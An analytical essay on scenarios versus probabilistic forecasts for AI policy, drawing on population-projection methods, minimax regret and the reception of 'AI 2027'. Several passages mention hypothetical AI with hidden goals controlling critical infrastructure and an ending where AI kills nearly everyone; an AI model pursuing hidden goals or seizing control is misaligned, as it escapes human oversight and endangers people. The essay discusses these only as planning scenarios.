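In "Transformation Economy", most firms automate the jobs that people can do remotely, and only half of the displaced workers find new ones. Falling wages and unemployment reduce consumer spending, which cancels almost all the growth that advanced AI should have brought. Much of the profit goes to companies overseas, and tax revenue falls just as welfare spending rises. In "Augmented Growth", the technology is equally capable, but laws, customs and a shortage of computing power keep humans involved in most tasks. Unemployment stays stable and real wages grow quickly.

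Finance officials need to know that mass unemployment and a shrinking tax base would arrive together, and a table of medians can hide this. Across the five scenarios, the median scores are 3 for capability, 3 for labour displacement and 2 for cooperation. Of the two scenarios with a capability of 3, one has a displacement of 2 and a cooperation score of 5, while the other has a displacement of 4 and a cooperation score of 1. An official who planned for the medians would be planning for a mixture of these two futures, which call for quite different policies.

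Demographers can answer that this complaint applies only to summary tables. Every sample path in a probabilistic projection has its own births, deaths and migration, and the final population follows from them. Norway's variants, not its simulations, hid the uncertainty about pensions by pairing many births with long lives. The demographers are right, but their answer depends on having a model that can generate the paths. For AI, that model would have to link chip supply, employment law, consumer spending and the behaviour of rival governments, whereas demographers start with an equation that is true by definition.

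Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI risk, adds that a preference about one factor can reverse when that factor is combined with another. Suppose someone would prefer human-level AI to arrive in 20 years rather than 5, and would prefer it to be easy to make safe. If it is easy to make safe, 5 years may be better, because the benefits would come 15 years sooner. Someone who studied timing and safety separately would miss this.

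A scenario is also useful for asking what a policy would do. The Government Office for Science recommends three exercises:

- Officials can choose a future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there.
- They can test a policy against all five scenarios.
- They can add a shock, such as a failure of the government's checks on AI systems, and see what breaks.

Suppose a department wants to retrain laid-off office workers for junior software jobs. In the scenario "Transformation Economy", firms in many sectors have almost stopped hiring beginners, and most new jobs require manual skill, physical presence or human contact. The programme would fail in that scenario, and officials can see this without estimating any probabilities.

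Lutz and Goldstein accept that ordinary probabilistic projections describe the whole range of uncertainty but don't show what would follow from a specific change in fertility or migration. Decision makers often want to know this, so some demographers who publish distributions also publish separate "if-then" scenarios.

### Percentages nobody can support

A forecast that went wrong illustrates the false-precision objection to probabilistic projections. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky once put a 90% chance on human-level AI arriving between 2005 and 2025, with 2018 the most likely year. *The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020), a paper for the Brookings Institution, quotes him later saying that the statement seemed "like complete gibberish" and that he couldn't say where the numbers had come from.

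Better data won't necessarily narrow the range of forecasts. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of software tasks that the best systems can complete about half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The Government Office for Science reports that this length grew from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling roughly every three months. Elsewhere the office gives a doubling time of about seven months, from earlier research. If the seven-month trend continues to the end of 2030, AI will be able to do tasks that take a person about two years of full-time work. The three-month trend gives about 3,000 years. Both trends come from real measurements, and a forecaster who chose one and put an 80% interval around it would probably leave out the other. The office says its high-capability scenarios don't simply extrapolate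 any single benchmark.

Lutz and Goldstein's defence, that readers should treat stated ranges as indicative, works better for population than for AI. Two methods gave 80% intervals for France that were 7 million and 26 million people wide, an embarrassing difference, but both were centred near 70 million. For AI, the choice of trend changes the projection more than a thousandfold.

Convergence Analysis also argues against relying on experts' judgement for forecasts. In a large survey, AI researchers gave widely differing answers, which changed with the wording of the question. In a 2019 tournament on AI progress, the forecasting site Metaculus only narrowly beat chance, although an earlier analysis of different AI questions had found it doing better. In a later tournament, domain experts and experienced forecasters debated AI risk for months, but their estimates failed to converge. The group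 therefore concludes that people who work on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or its long-term future, should use scenario planning alongside forecasting. It thinks scenarios can help to find the questions that forecasters should answer.

The Belgian demographer Ron Lesthaeghe made a related complaint about population forecasts. According to Lutz and Goldstein, he found probabilistic forecasts "too mechanistic" because they ignore most of what scientists know about why people have children, die or migrate. An example in their collection supports him. Joop de Beer and Maarten Alders fitted a statistical model to past Dutch fertility and got a 95% interval for 2050 of 0.6 to 2.8 children per woman. They then looked at first, second and later births separately, and decided that 1.1 to 2.3 was more appropriate. Knowledge about families, which the statistical model couldn't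 have supplied, cut the width of the interval almost in half.

Lutz and Goldstein reply that the complaint mostly applies to models that extrapolate past rates or reuse past errors, and less to forecasts built on experts' arguments. That is a good defence of the method Lutz and Scherbov used for Austria, but it doesn't help much with AI, where extrapolating means choosing between two years and 3,000 years, and the experts say they have little confidence in their own predictions.

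These arguments are a reason not to publish a full distribution for AI, but they are weaker against a rough judgement about one decision. The ministry with the retraining programme only had to decide whether quick displacement was more or less than 5% likely. Two advisers who put the chance at 15% and 60% would still both fund the programme.

### Futures with no record, and futures from films

Before September 2001, the FBI and the US aviation authority had warnings that terrorists might use aircraft as weapons. According to Montgomery and Nelson, the agencies didn't act because they thought such a plot highly unlikely. People tend to round small probabilities down to zero and do nothing about the outcome, however bad it would be. Scenario planners start with the consequences instead, an approach the sociologist Lee Clarke calls possibilistic thinking. Earlier in 2001, American officials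 played through a fictional smallpox attack in an exercise called Dark Winter. They learned that hospitals had no spare capacity and that state and federal authorities would clash over the response. These lessons would apply to most epidemics, whatever the chance of a smallpox attack.

A scenario like "Take-Off" has the same use. No one has data on what happens when an AI system with hidden goals controls critical infrastructure, but a department can still find out whether it could run its services without that system.

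The danger of leaving the record behind is that anything can go into a story. Montgomery and Nelson's main target is what they call "futurethink", the habit of predicting the effects of AI from fictional scenarios instead of estimating risks. They think invented scenarios can be useful, but they list several ways in which these mislead the people who use them:

- Vivid, frightening scenarios make people forget about probability altogether.
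- Decision makers may fix on one scenario out of several, and the missing probabilities do nothing to prevent it.
- Details make a story feel more likely, although every added condition makes it less likely.

The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging a detailed story more probable than one of its parts, and "Take-Off" shows why it matters. In its story, AI overtakes experts by 2029, the leading American companies combine in a partnership with their government, the US and China enter an arms race, a system has hidden goals, and officials give that system control of critical infrastructure. If each of these has a 70% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all five is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Someone who has just read several pages of the story will probably think it more likely than that.

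Exotic scenarios can also displace ordinary ones. Montgomery and Nelson cite the psychologist Nancy Kanwisher, who found that 90% of the nuclear war scenarios at the American research institute RAND in 1960 assumed a surprise attack on the United States, although such an attack was very unlikely. Planning for it led the military to keep weapons ready for immediate launch, which made an accidental war more likely. The Government Office for Science seems aware of this kind of problem, because it tells officials to ask whether their own proposals make some scenarios more likely. Officials can only answer that by thinking about likelihood.

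The British set avoids some of these faults. It includes a dull future, "Slow Burn", and in 2026 the Government Office for Science added "Augmented Growth" to balance risks with opportunities. The office had deliberately left largely favourable futures out of the first five scenarios because most of the experts it spoke to thought governments would have to act to contain the risks and secure the benefits. That makes sense for scenarios that leave out government action, but anyone who took those five as a fair sample of the future would have been too pessimistic.

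Montgomery and Nelson's own remedy has held up poorly. They wanted scenarios to change as little as possible about the world, and so to avoid machine-learning approaches that didn't exist yet. A planner who followed this advice in 2020 would have had to leave out the training methods behind today's reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Excluding "heroic assumptions" is a judgement about probability, and here it ruled out something that happened within five years.

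### What the choice of scenarios decides

Even a planner who isn't swayed by vivid stories must eventually choose between policies. Decision theorists have a rule for choosing without probabilities, called minimax regret. The invented figures below show what a government would lose, in billions, under three levels of preparation for AI.

| Invented losses | Progress slows | Progress continues | Take-off |
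|---|---|---|---|
| Light preparation | 1 | 12 | 60 |
| Staged preparation | 4 | 6 | 30 |
| Full preparation | 10 | 10 | 14 |

A policy's regret in a scenario is its loss minus the smallest loss that any policy has in that scenario. If progress slows, the best policy is light preparation, with a loss of 1, so staged preparation has a regret of 3 and full preparation a regret of 9. The same subtraction in the other columns gives the following table.

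| Regret | Progress slows | Progress continues | Take-off | Largest, all three | Largest, without take-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light preparation | 0 | 6 | 46 | 46 | 6 |
| Staged preparation | 3 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 3 |
| Full preparation | 9 | 4 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

Under minimax regret, the planner picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. With all three scenarios, that policy is full preparation, with a largest regret of 9. Without the take-off scenario, it is staged preparation, with a largest regret of 3. So the decision to include or exclude take-off determines the policy, even though no one has assigned any probabilities.

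We can work out which probabilities would lead to the same choice. Compared with staged preparation, full preparation loses 6 more if progress slows, 4 more if it continues, and 16 less in a take-off. Let p be the chance of a take-off. If the only alternative is that progress slows, full preparation has the lower expected loss when

16p > 6(1 − p)

which means p above 6/22, or 27%. If the only alternative is that progress continues, the threshold is 4/20, or 20%. So a planner who includes the column and applies the rule acts like someone who thinks a take-off has at least a 20 to 27% chance. Leaving the column out has the same effect as setting the chance to zero.

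The invented severity of the extreme scenario matters as much as its presence. If staged preparation lost 22 in a take-off instead of 30, its largest regret would be 8 and it would be the choice under the rule. Whoever writes the most frightening scenario therefore has a great deal of influence over the result. Removing a mild scenario also matters. The Department of Health and Social Care kept only the three higher-capability scenarios when it adapted the British set. In the table, dropping the column for slow progress cuts the largest regret of full preparation from 9 to 4, which makes the most expensive option look like an easy choice.

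Scenario planners can fairly say that they don't recommend this rule. The Government Office for Science tells officials to look for actions that help in several scenarios, and to decide what to measure to tell which future is approaching. That advice is good where such actions exist, but in the table no policy is best in more than one column. Convergence Analysis admits that this is usually the case, and that planners must then decide which group of scenarios is more likely.

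Watching for signs of a take-off may be the better defence. If a government can start with staged preparation and switch to full preparation in time, its loss in a take-off might well fall below 23, which would make staged preparation the minimax choice. But "Take-Off" and "Transformation Economy" both begin in 2029, so a department that waited for clear signs might have only months to hire and train people.

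### Only one fast future

Of the five British scenarios, only "Take-Off" has a capability score above 3, and it also scores 1 for both security and cooperation. A department whose plan fails in that scenario can't tell whether the cause is very capable AI, unsafe systems, or an arms race between governments, and each would call for a different remedy.

The Government Office for Science can reply with its evidence on how the uncertainties affect one another. Safety measures tend to lag behind capability, and the lag may grow when progress speeds up. Greater capability also encourages governments to race. On this view, a scenario that separated the three scores would lose the cause and effect that make scenarios worth reading.

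However, the office also notes that very capable systems or serious security failures could push countries to cooperate, as happens in "Augmented Growth", where dangerous incidents lead allies to agree on safety standards. A fast future in which governments cooperate would therefore be coherent, but the set doesn't include one.

The Centre for Future Generations' Diplomacy and Arms Race scenarios let planners compare a future in which states cooperate with one in which they race. Both scenarios assume that the computing power used to train the largest model grows by a factor of 3.25 each year, and AI takes over AI research at the same pace in both until 2027, after which they diverge. The growth assumption also shows that scenarios can include numbers without assigning probabilities.

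The Government Office for Science's first set included two scenarios with a capability score of 5. "Unpredictable Advanced AI" scored 1 for safety and "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge" scored 4. The Office merged them in 2026 because they overlapped. The original pair didn't isolate the effect of safety either, since access and use also differed sharply, and cooperation was low in both. Small sets generally have this problem. Even if each uncertainty has a linear effect that doesn't depend on the others, separating the effects of six uncertainties requires at least seven scenarios. Five scenarios can't separate them all, however carefully they are chosen.

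Departments can fill the gap by writing their own variants, as the office encourages, but they would then have to choose among thousands of possible variants. Kilian and colleagues, whose work Convergence Analysis reviews, faced 15,116,544 combinations of 14 factors. They reduced these to four scenarios by asking experts for forecasts and using a computer to find clusters. Their scenarios are therefore only as good as those forecasts, even though scenario planning was supposed to work without forecasts.

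### "Likely" and "expected"

The Government Office for Science declines to estimate likelihoods, but it writes in its key findings that by 2030 AI systems "will likely operate even more autonomously". It also expects the market for the most advanced AI to remain highly concentrated, and AI to become the main source of Britain's continued productivity growth.

The office adds that readers shouldn't interpret these findings as predictions, because they describe themes that recur across most or all of the scenarios. This is a good defence of some of the findings. Capabilities rise in all five scenarios, so a department can plan for better AI without knowing which scenario will happen. French officials can similarly plan for an older population in 2040 whichever of Insee's assumptions turns out to be right, but that is because the people concerned have already been born. Capabilities rise in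 all five British scenarios because the office decided that even the slowest should have better AI than today's, which is a reasonable decision but still a forecast.

The other two findings, a concentrated market and large productivity gains, don't hold in every scenario. In "Open Frontier", many companies and countries compete to build the best systems. In "Slow Burn", AI adds very little to economic growth. Calling the findings "expected" implies that these two scenarios are less likely. A budget official would want to know how much less likely, and "expected" could mean anything from 55 to 95%.

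## The case for combining them: probabilities conditional on a scenario

Some demographers think a budget official can keep using scenarios and still learn how likely each one is and how bad it could get. They make conditional probabilistic forecasts by treating a scenario as a region of a larger probability distribution, calculating how much of the distribution lies in that region, and describing how outcomes vary within it.

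### Sorting 2,000 futures

Sanderson and colleagues began with a world population forecast that three of them had published in 2001. It divides the world into 13 regions. For every region and every year up to 2100, a computer added random deviations to the expected fertility and mortality. The deviations persisted strongly from one year to the next and were correlated across regions (0.7 for fertility and 0.9 for mortality). Repeating this process produced 2,000 sample paths.

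Sanderson and colleagues' new step was to sort the 2,000 paths by average world fertility and life expectancy from 2000 to 2050. They divided the paths into thirds on each measure, which makes nine groups. The model treats deviations in fertility and mortality as unrelated, so each group should contain about a ninth of the paths, which gives it a probability of about 11%.

In the group with low fertility and medium life expectancy, the median world population in 2050 is 7.7 billion, with an 80% interval of 7.0 to 8.3 billion. With high fertility and medium life expectancy, the median is 10.0 billion, with an 80% interval of 9.2 to 10.9 billion. The median across all 2,000 paths is 8.8 billion.

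Ordinary variants could have supplied the three central numbers, but they couldn't have shown that the two intervals don't overlap or how much uncertainty is left inside each group. The 80% interval is about 3.1 billion wide for all the paths together, and 1.3 and 1.7 billion wide inside the two groups. So a planner who knew which third the world would end up in for both births and lifespans would still face about half the original range.

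The stated cut-offs between low, medium and high fertility, 1.6 and 1.8 children per woman, look too low for an average over 2000 to 2050, since the world rate was about 2.7 in 2000. The sorting into thirds would work the same way with other cut-offs.

Comparing the groups also shows whether fertility or lifespan matters more for a given decision. Among the paths with medium fertility, going from the shortest lives to the longest raises the median population from 8.3 to 9.2 billion, much less than the 2.3 billion difference between low and high fertility. The two have nearly equal effects on the share of people over 60. High fertility lowers the median share from 25% to about 19%, and long lives raise it from just under 20% to 24%. Births therefore matter most for planning food supplies, while both births and lifespans matter for planning pensions.

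A named scenario can be one of these groups. In 1994, governments meeting in Cairo agreed on a programme to improve both health care and family planning. Lutz argued the next year that the United Nations should publish a matching scenario, with fewer births and longer lives. In the sorted forecast, that scenario is the group with low fertility and high life expectancy, which has its own probability and interval.

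### How much ten years of waiting would teach

A country that may need a retirement fund can raise taxes now or wait ten years for a better projection. Sanderson and colleagues used their paths to estimate how much better the later projection would be. They split the paths at the median world population for 2010, 6.83 billion, and treated each half as the forecast someone would make in 2010 after seeing a population below or above that figure. They call these forecasts with future jump-off dates.

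The relative spread in the table is the width of the 80% interval divided by the median.

| | Made in 2000 | Made in 2010, population below median | Made in 2010, population above median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median for 2050 (billions) | 8.80 | 8.15 | 9.52 |
| Relative spread for 2050 | 0.352 | 0.294 | 0.279 |
| Median for 2100 (billions) | 8.41 | 7.65 | 9.33 |
| Relative spread for 2100 | 0.779 | 0.716 | 0.734 |
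| Chance of more than 12 billion in 2100 | 10.6% | 3.6% | 17.5% |

Waiting ten years narrows the relative spread by 16 to 21% for 2050 but by only 6 to 8% for 2100. A government that delayed its retirement fund in the hope of more certainty would still lack a clear answer.

The medians move much more than the spreads. A forecaster who raised the figure for 2100 by 900 million people in 2010 would seem to have made a serious mistake in 2000, but a revision like this happens in half of the paths, even though the method hasn't changed. Revised forecasts of AI progress should be read the same way, since a revision doesn't by itself prove that the earlier forecast was bad.

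A fifth is probably an underestimate of what people would learn. The imaginary forecaster of 2010 finds out only whether the population is above or below one number, whereas a real one would also know the latest birth and death rates, and might have better theories or news of an epidemic. So far, the forecast has done well when updated with this one piece of information. The world had about 7 billion people in 2010, above the median. The paths above the median in 2010 had a median of 7.79 billion for 2020, compared with 7.54 billion for all paths, and the actual figure was about 7.8 billion.

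### Checking a claim about policy

Conditional forecasts can also expose an implausible claim. According to Sanderson and colleagues, the first discussion of them in demography was a 1997 paper by Juha Alho. Alho turned a set of world population scenarios by Lutz and others into a probability distribution. He then treated the United Nations projections for 2025 as the same forecast, conditional on family planning programmes succeeding. He found that the UN's high and low variants would have a 75% chance of containing the outcome only if the programmes reduced the variance by at least 42%. Alho called this "much too high to be credible", because governments in industrialised countries had had so little effect on fertility in the past. The chance that the UN range would contain the outcome was therefore lower than 75%.

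We can estimate how much lower by assuming that both distributions are normal with the same mean. The middle 75% of a normal distribution extends 1.15 standard deviations either side of the mean. Cutting the variance by 42% reduces the standard deviation to √0.58, or 0.76, of its old value, so the UN range extends 1.15 × 0.76 = 0.88 original standard deviations either side. If the programmes did not change the spread, the range would contain the outcome about 62% of the time. If they cut the variance by 20%, it would do so about 67% of the time.

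Officials could use the check on promises about AI. Suppose forecasters gave an 80% interval of 0.5 to 3.5 million for the number of workers AI will displace by 2030, and a labour ministry announced that its new employment law would keep the number between 1.5 and 2.5 million, also with 80% probability. The ministry's range is a third as wide, which means a variance a ninth as large. The ministry would therefore be claiming that its law removes 89% of the variance, including whatever comes from the pace of AI research in other countries. A finance ministry could reasonably refuse to believe that claim.

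### Distributions inside a story

Climate planners have faced nearly the same choice as AI planners. In 2000 the IPCC, the United Nations panel on climate science, published 40 greenhouse gas emissions scenarios, grouped under four storylines about globalisation and the environment. It called the scenarios equally sound and gave no probabilities. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected that users would then make up their own probabilities, and that experts would make better ones. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic answered that nobody could estimate how population, growth, technology and diets would interact, so any percentages would be spurious.

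Brian O'Neill, one of Sanderson's co-authors, proposed a compromise in Lutz and Goldstein's collection. Planners would leave the storylines without probabilities but assign probability distributions to the trends within each one. He argued that people can judge a trend better when they know what kind of world to imagine. For example, it's hard to put a probability distribution on economic growth over the next 50 years, but somewhat easier if the story says that trade barriers are coming down.

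O'Neill tried this on a storyline called A2, a world of self-reliant regions where fertility and mortality stay high. From 1,000 of the simulated population paths, he kept the 32 with fertility in the top third, life expectancy in the bottom third and migration in the middle third, in both rich and developing countries. Their 95% interval for world population in 2100 was 7 to 15 billion. The IPCC had used a single figure of 15 billion for A2, about 4 billion above the median of O'Neill's paths. Demographers had lowered their expectations for fertility since that figure was calculated, which explains most of the gap. The IPCC's figure was therefore extreme even within A2, so anyone who used it to test a climate policy was unknowingly testing an unlikely version of the storyline.

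The number of surviving paths also seems to indicate how likely each storyline is. A2 had 32, the B2 storyline had 14, and the population assumptions that A1 and B1 share had only seven. But O'Neill did not put much weight on these numbers, because they depend heavily on how closely the model ties fertility in rich countries to fertility in poor ones, and there is little evidence about that.

Nobody can draw a reliable distribution from seven paths, and each detail added to a story leaves fewer of them. The British AI scenarios have scores on six uncertainties. If a forecaster simulated 2,000 AI futures and split them into thirds on each of the six, and the six were independent, each combination would contain fewer than three futures on average. To give a scenario a probability and a spread, forecasters need to define it with far fewer conditions than a good story has.

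### Building the distribution from the scenarios

The AI planner has no simulated futures to sort, so may want to turn existing scenarios into a distribution. Demographers have argued about this shortcut too. One example is the straight-line method that Lutz and Scherbov used for Austria, which demographers call random scenarios.

Joshua Goldstein defends a version of the shortcut in the collection he edited with Lutz. A high birth rate is fairly common in a single year but much rarer as an average over several decades, because the ups and downs partly cancel. Goldstein therefore set his high and low fertility scenarios to the ends of the 95% interval for the long-run average. He projected the female population of the United States from 1990 with only three scenarios, and the range for total population was almost identical to that of a full simulation based on Lee and Tuljapurkar's model.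 The match is partly luck, because the large scenario makes the range too wide by combining many births with long lives, while the smooth paths make it too narrow by leaving out short-term swings in fertility.

The old-age dependency ratio came out badly at first because, as in Norway's variants, few elderly people always came with few workers. For 2040, the scenarios gave 27.9 to 36.5 million women over 65 and 64.2 to 94.8 million of working age, but the ratio ranged only from 0.39 to 0.43. Goldstein corrected this with a standard approximation for the variance of a ratio:

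σ² ≈ (O/W)² × (c₁² + c₂² − 2ρc₁c₂)

O and W are the medium numbers of elderly people and workers, c₁ and c₂ are their standard deviations divided by their means (0.07 and 0.10), and ρ is the correlation between them. Setting ρ to 1 roughly reproduces the original range. But the elderly of 2040 were all born before the forecast began, so future fertility affects only the number of workers, and the correlation should be close to zero. With ρ = 0, σ is 0.41 × √(0.07² + 0.10²) = 0.05, and the range of two standard deviations on either side is 0.31 to 0.51. This is five times as wide as the original range, and ranges calculated this way follow the full simulation closely for the first 40 or 50 years.

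In the same collection, Shripad Tuljapurkar, Ronald Lee and Qi Li argue against random scenarios. They compared straight-line paths with paths that receive a new shock every year. In a simple model where both methods had the same long-run variance in growth rates, the variance of the population rose with the square of time for the straight-line paths and in proportion to time for the paths with yearly shocks. As in the Austrian test, the straight-line paths spread out too slowly at first.

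They then projected the American population to 2096. For the random scenarios they used the range of official assumptions, 1.6 to 2.2 children per woman. The averages from the two methods were close, but the random scenarios gave much narrower intervals for total population, births and the dependency ratio. In the random scenarios, the dependency ratio after 90 years still had a correlation of nearly 0.8 with its starting value, while in the simulation with yearly shocks the correlation had dropped to about 0.3 within 25 years. The random scenarios therefore wouldn't reveal whether a pension fund could survive a bad decade followed by a good one.

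The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Goldstein took the width of his scenarios from the statistical model he was trying to match, while Tuljapurkar and his colleagues took theirs from officials. The random scenarios failed mostly because the official range was too narrow, and Tuljapurkar, Lee and Li say that randomising such a range won't capture how much birth rates vary. They add that the 2001 method, which Sanderson and colleagues sorted into groups, has yearly fluctuations and removes some of the problem. Even well-chosen scenarios don't contain the correlation, though, so Goldstein had to bring it in from outside.

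For AI, this is a good argument against spreading percentages over the five British scenarios. The only scenario with a capability score of 5, "Take-Off", has a cooperation score of 1, so a planner who gave it a 20% weight would be assuming that very capable AI never arrives in a world where governments cooperate. That pairing was chosen to make a useful story, not to estimate a correlation. Lutz and Goldstein's advice to use either scenarios without probabilities or full distributions seems right here. Sorted paths follow this advice because they come from a full distribution.

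### Which side of 24%?

A planner without a full probability distribution can still use one with only a few outcomes. The Government Office for Science groups its five scenarios under three trajectories for 2030, in which AI outperforms humans at a minority of cognitive tasks, matches most humans at most of them, or outperforms experts at virtually all of them. The five scenarios overlap, but the three capability levels are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities can add up to 100% if someone settles the borderline cases in advance.

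They correspond to the three columns of the invented loss table in the case for keeping scenarios, where full preparation lost 16 billion less than staged preparation in a take-off, 6 billion more if progress slowed and 4 billion more if it continued. Let p be the probability of a take-off, and split the rest evenly between the other two. Full preparation then costs an average of 5 billion more when there is no take-off, and it has the lower expected loss when

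16p > 5(1 − p)

which means p above 5/21, or about 24%. As with the retraining programme, planners only have to agree on which side of the line the chance falls. If one adviser says 15% and another 60%, they don't agree, and then it makes sense to pay for better forecasts.

The even split is a guess, but it matters little, because any other split leaves the threshold between the 20% and 27% already calculated. Light preparation is never the best option under an even split. Even if the chance of a take-off were only 5%, light preparation would beat staged preparation only if the chance of a slowdown were above 80%.

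The line depends much more on what happens inside the take-off region. The table gives staged preparation a single loss of 30 billion there. Suppose instead that it loses 20 billion in four take-offs out of five and 120 billion in the fifth. A scenario describing a typical take-off would use the 20 billion loss, which puts the line at 5/11, or 45%. The average loss is 40 billion, which puts it at 5/31, or 16%. A planner who thinks a take-off has a 30% chance would therefore choose staged preparation based on the typical loss, but full preparation based on the average, which accounts for the spread of losses.

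We can also estimate the value of waiting in money, as Sanderson's later starting dates suggest. Suppose the chance of a take-off is 24% today, so that staged and full preparation both have an expected loss of about 11 billion. A year of new evidence will move the chance to either 10% or 38%, with equal probability. The government would then choose staged preparation at 10%, with an expected loss of 7.5 billion, and full preparation at 38%, with an expected loss of 11.5 billion. The average is 9.5 billion, so the evidence is worth about 1.5 billion, and waiting makes sense only if a year's delay costs less than that. If the evidence would only move the chance to 20% or 28%, it is worth about 0.4 billion. The population figures suggest that a planner can wait a long time and learn fairly little.

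### Forecasts attached to AI scenarios

Someone still has to estimate the chance of a take-off, or of the steps that lead to one. At their 2023 AI Pathways workshop, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, combined a range of scenarios with probability forecasts from Metaculus's professional forecasters and from subject experts. They wanted to find the policies that would most reduce the existential risk from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend.

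The Foresight Institute, another non-profit, later used the same name for a project that began with futures people might want. Petrini and Erkers wrote its two scenarios from expert interviews and several rounds of comments. In "Tool AI", developers hold back from autonomous agents and build powerful systems that people control as tools. The other, "d/acc", follows an idea of Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, that societies should speed up technologies that favour defence and spread power widely. Metaculus hosted a forecasting competition on the project's questions. It ended in November 2025, according to the *AI Pathways* website, but people can keep forecasting until 2030, so nobody can fully score the results yet. Still, a dated question about one event on the way to a "Tool AI" world will usually have a clear answer, unlike a whole scenario.

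Conditional forecasts can mislead when the condition is a policy, a problem the population example avoids. A planner who wants to know whether strict AI rules would help might ask forecasters for the risk of a catastrophe if governments adopt the rules, and the risk if they don't. Suppose a serious warning incident happens in 30% of futures, and governments adopt the rules in 80% of the futures with an incident and 10% of those without. Suppose also that the rules halve the risk in both cases, from 20% to 10% after an incident and from 4% to 2% otherwise. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would then put the risk at about 8% if governments adopt the rules and 5% if they don't, because governments mostly adopt them in futures that are already dangerous. A minister comparing the two figures would wrongly conclude that the rules increase the risk.

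Sanderson and colleagues don't have this problem, because fertility and mortality are unrelated in their model, so choosing the paths with few births doesn't also select for long or short lives. In AI policy, almost everything a government does will be a response to something else that affects the risk. The forecasters would have to give four numbers instead of two, one for each combination of an incident or no incident and the rules or no rules.

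## Do readers take the central case for a forecast?

Giving a minister four numbers helps only if the minister uses all four. Supporters of each format believe theirs is the one people understand. Lutz and Scherbov argued that anyone who sees high, medium and low lines will treat them as a range of uncertainty, so an agency may as well state the probability. Scenario writers reply that officials can follow a story much more easily than a percentile. Both claims are about how readers behave, and demographers have observed their readers for decades.

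### What users do with a middle variant

Most users of population projections want one likely path to put into their own models of school places, social security or energy demand. Lutz, Sanderson and Scherbov (1999), in *Expert-based probabilistic population projections*, observed that these users will treat that path as a forecast whether the agency calls it a medium variant, a central scenario or the median of a distribution. This is a problem for people who want to replace variants with probabilities, including Lutz, because users can ignore the rest of a distribution as easily as they can ignore high and low variants.

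In Lutz and Goldstein's collection, John Long and Frederick Hollmann describe how the US Census Bureau tried to keep readers from picking out one of its projections as the most likely. From the 1950s to the 1970s, the Bureau kept revising its fertility assumptions as the baby boom came and went, and defended itself by insisting that it published projections and not forecasts. It labelled the alternative series with letters or numbers instead of "high", "medium" and "low", and sometimes published an even number of series so that there was no middle one.

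Leaving out a middle projection didn't stop people from using the projections as forecasts. By 1980, critics inside and outside the Bureau were pointing this out, and most users still wanted a single number. Someone who needs one figure and receives four, say 250, 270, 290 and 310 million, can average them to get 280 million, a central forecast that no demographer has checked.

In 1988 the Census Bureau published 30 projection series, 27 of which combined high, middle and low values for fertility, mortality and immigration. The Bureau has kept a central series ever since. Its *2023 National Population Projections Tables* (2023) contain a "main series (or middle scenario)" and three alternatives that differ only in immigration.

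Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, published two long-term scenarios in 1991 without ranking them, but the pair didn't become the standard either. *Population and labour force scenarios* (2002) describes a later European set whose Baseline scenario was meant to match the member states' medium variants closely. By 2006, Eurostat was presenting a single scenario, "Trend", from a larger set (Lanzieri, *Long-term population projections at national level*). Both agencies ended up with a central case after trying to do without one. Eurostat's users may have asked for this, or the office may have preferred it.

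Britain's AI scenarios have no official central case, but readers could still take the middle one for a forecast. In the list of five, that is "Augmented Growth", which comes third and shares the median capability score. In the Department of Health and Social Care's list of three, it is "Transformation Economy". An official who planned for the middle scenario would therefore prepare for good times using the first list and mass unemployment using the second. We don't know that officials read the lists this way, but the population record suggests that some will.

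### A story with a year in its title

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, ran into the problem with a single scenario in April 2025. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes, month by month, how AI takes over coding and then AI research at a fictional American company. By the end of 2027 the company has superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task. The story has one ending in which the company slows down and people keep control, and another in which AI kills nearly everyone in 2030.

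The authors called *AI 2027* their "best guess" and wrote that their goal was "predictive accuracy". In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) later checked it against events like any other forecast. Readers who took it for a forecast were therefore right, but they misunderstood what the year in the title meant.

Kokotajlo's median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2027 when the group began its first draft in January 2024. By AGI he meant AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His median moved to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication. The group considered moving the whole story back a year but decided against it. Kokotajlo explained in the discussion under *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* that a rewrite would have taken a lot of time without changing the implications, and that 2027 was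 still his mode, the most likely single year.

*AI 2027* disclosed in its first footnote that its authors' medians were somewhat later than the story's timeline and that the story showed "something like our mode". The launch announcement, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, was more candid. It explained that the year stayed because 2027 was still Kokotajlo's modal prediction and because "it would be annoying to change". It also suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

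These descriptions are consistent, though someone without statistical training could easily think they contradict each other. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 15% in 2027, 13% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, with the other 49% spread thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027. The median is 2030, because the running total passes 50% that year. AGI has an 80% chance of arriving after 2027, so a scenario in which it arrives that year is 80th-percentile fast. A reader who hears that 2027 is the "most likely year" will probably not guess that the forecaster thinks AGI is four times as likely to arrive after 2027 as by the end of it.

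In late December 2025 the group published a new model with later dates, and newspapers reported a retreat. The *Guardian*'s story, reprinted as the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, said Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". It contrasted 2027 with the early 2030s for AI that codes by itself, and gave 2034 for superintelligence. The reporter mentioned that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and quoted Kokotajlo's remark that the group's timelines were already longer than 2027 when the scenario was published, but made the comparison anyway. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported a delay of about three years. The least accurate story was in the business magazine *Inc.*, where *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) said Kokotajlo had predicted that the world would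 end in April 2027. The scenario has no such event, and people die only in one of its endings, in 2030.

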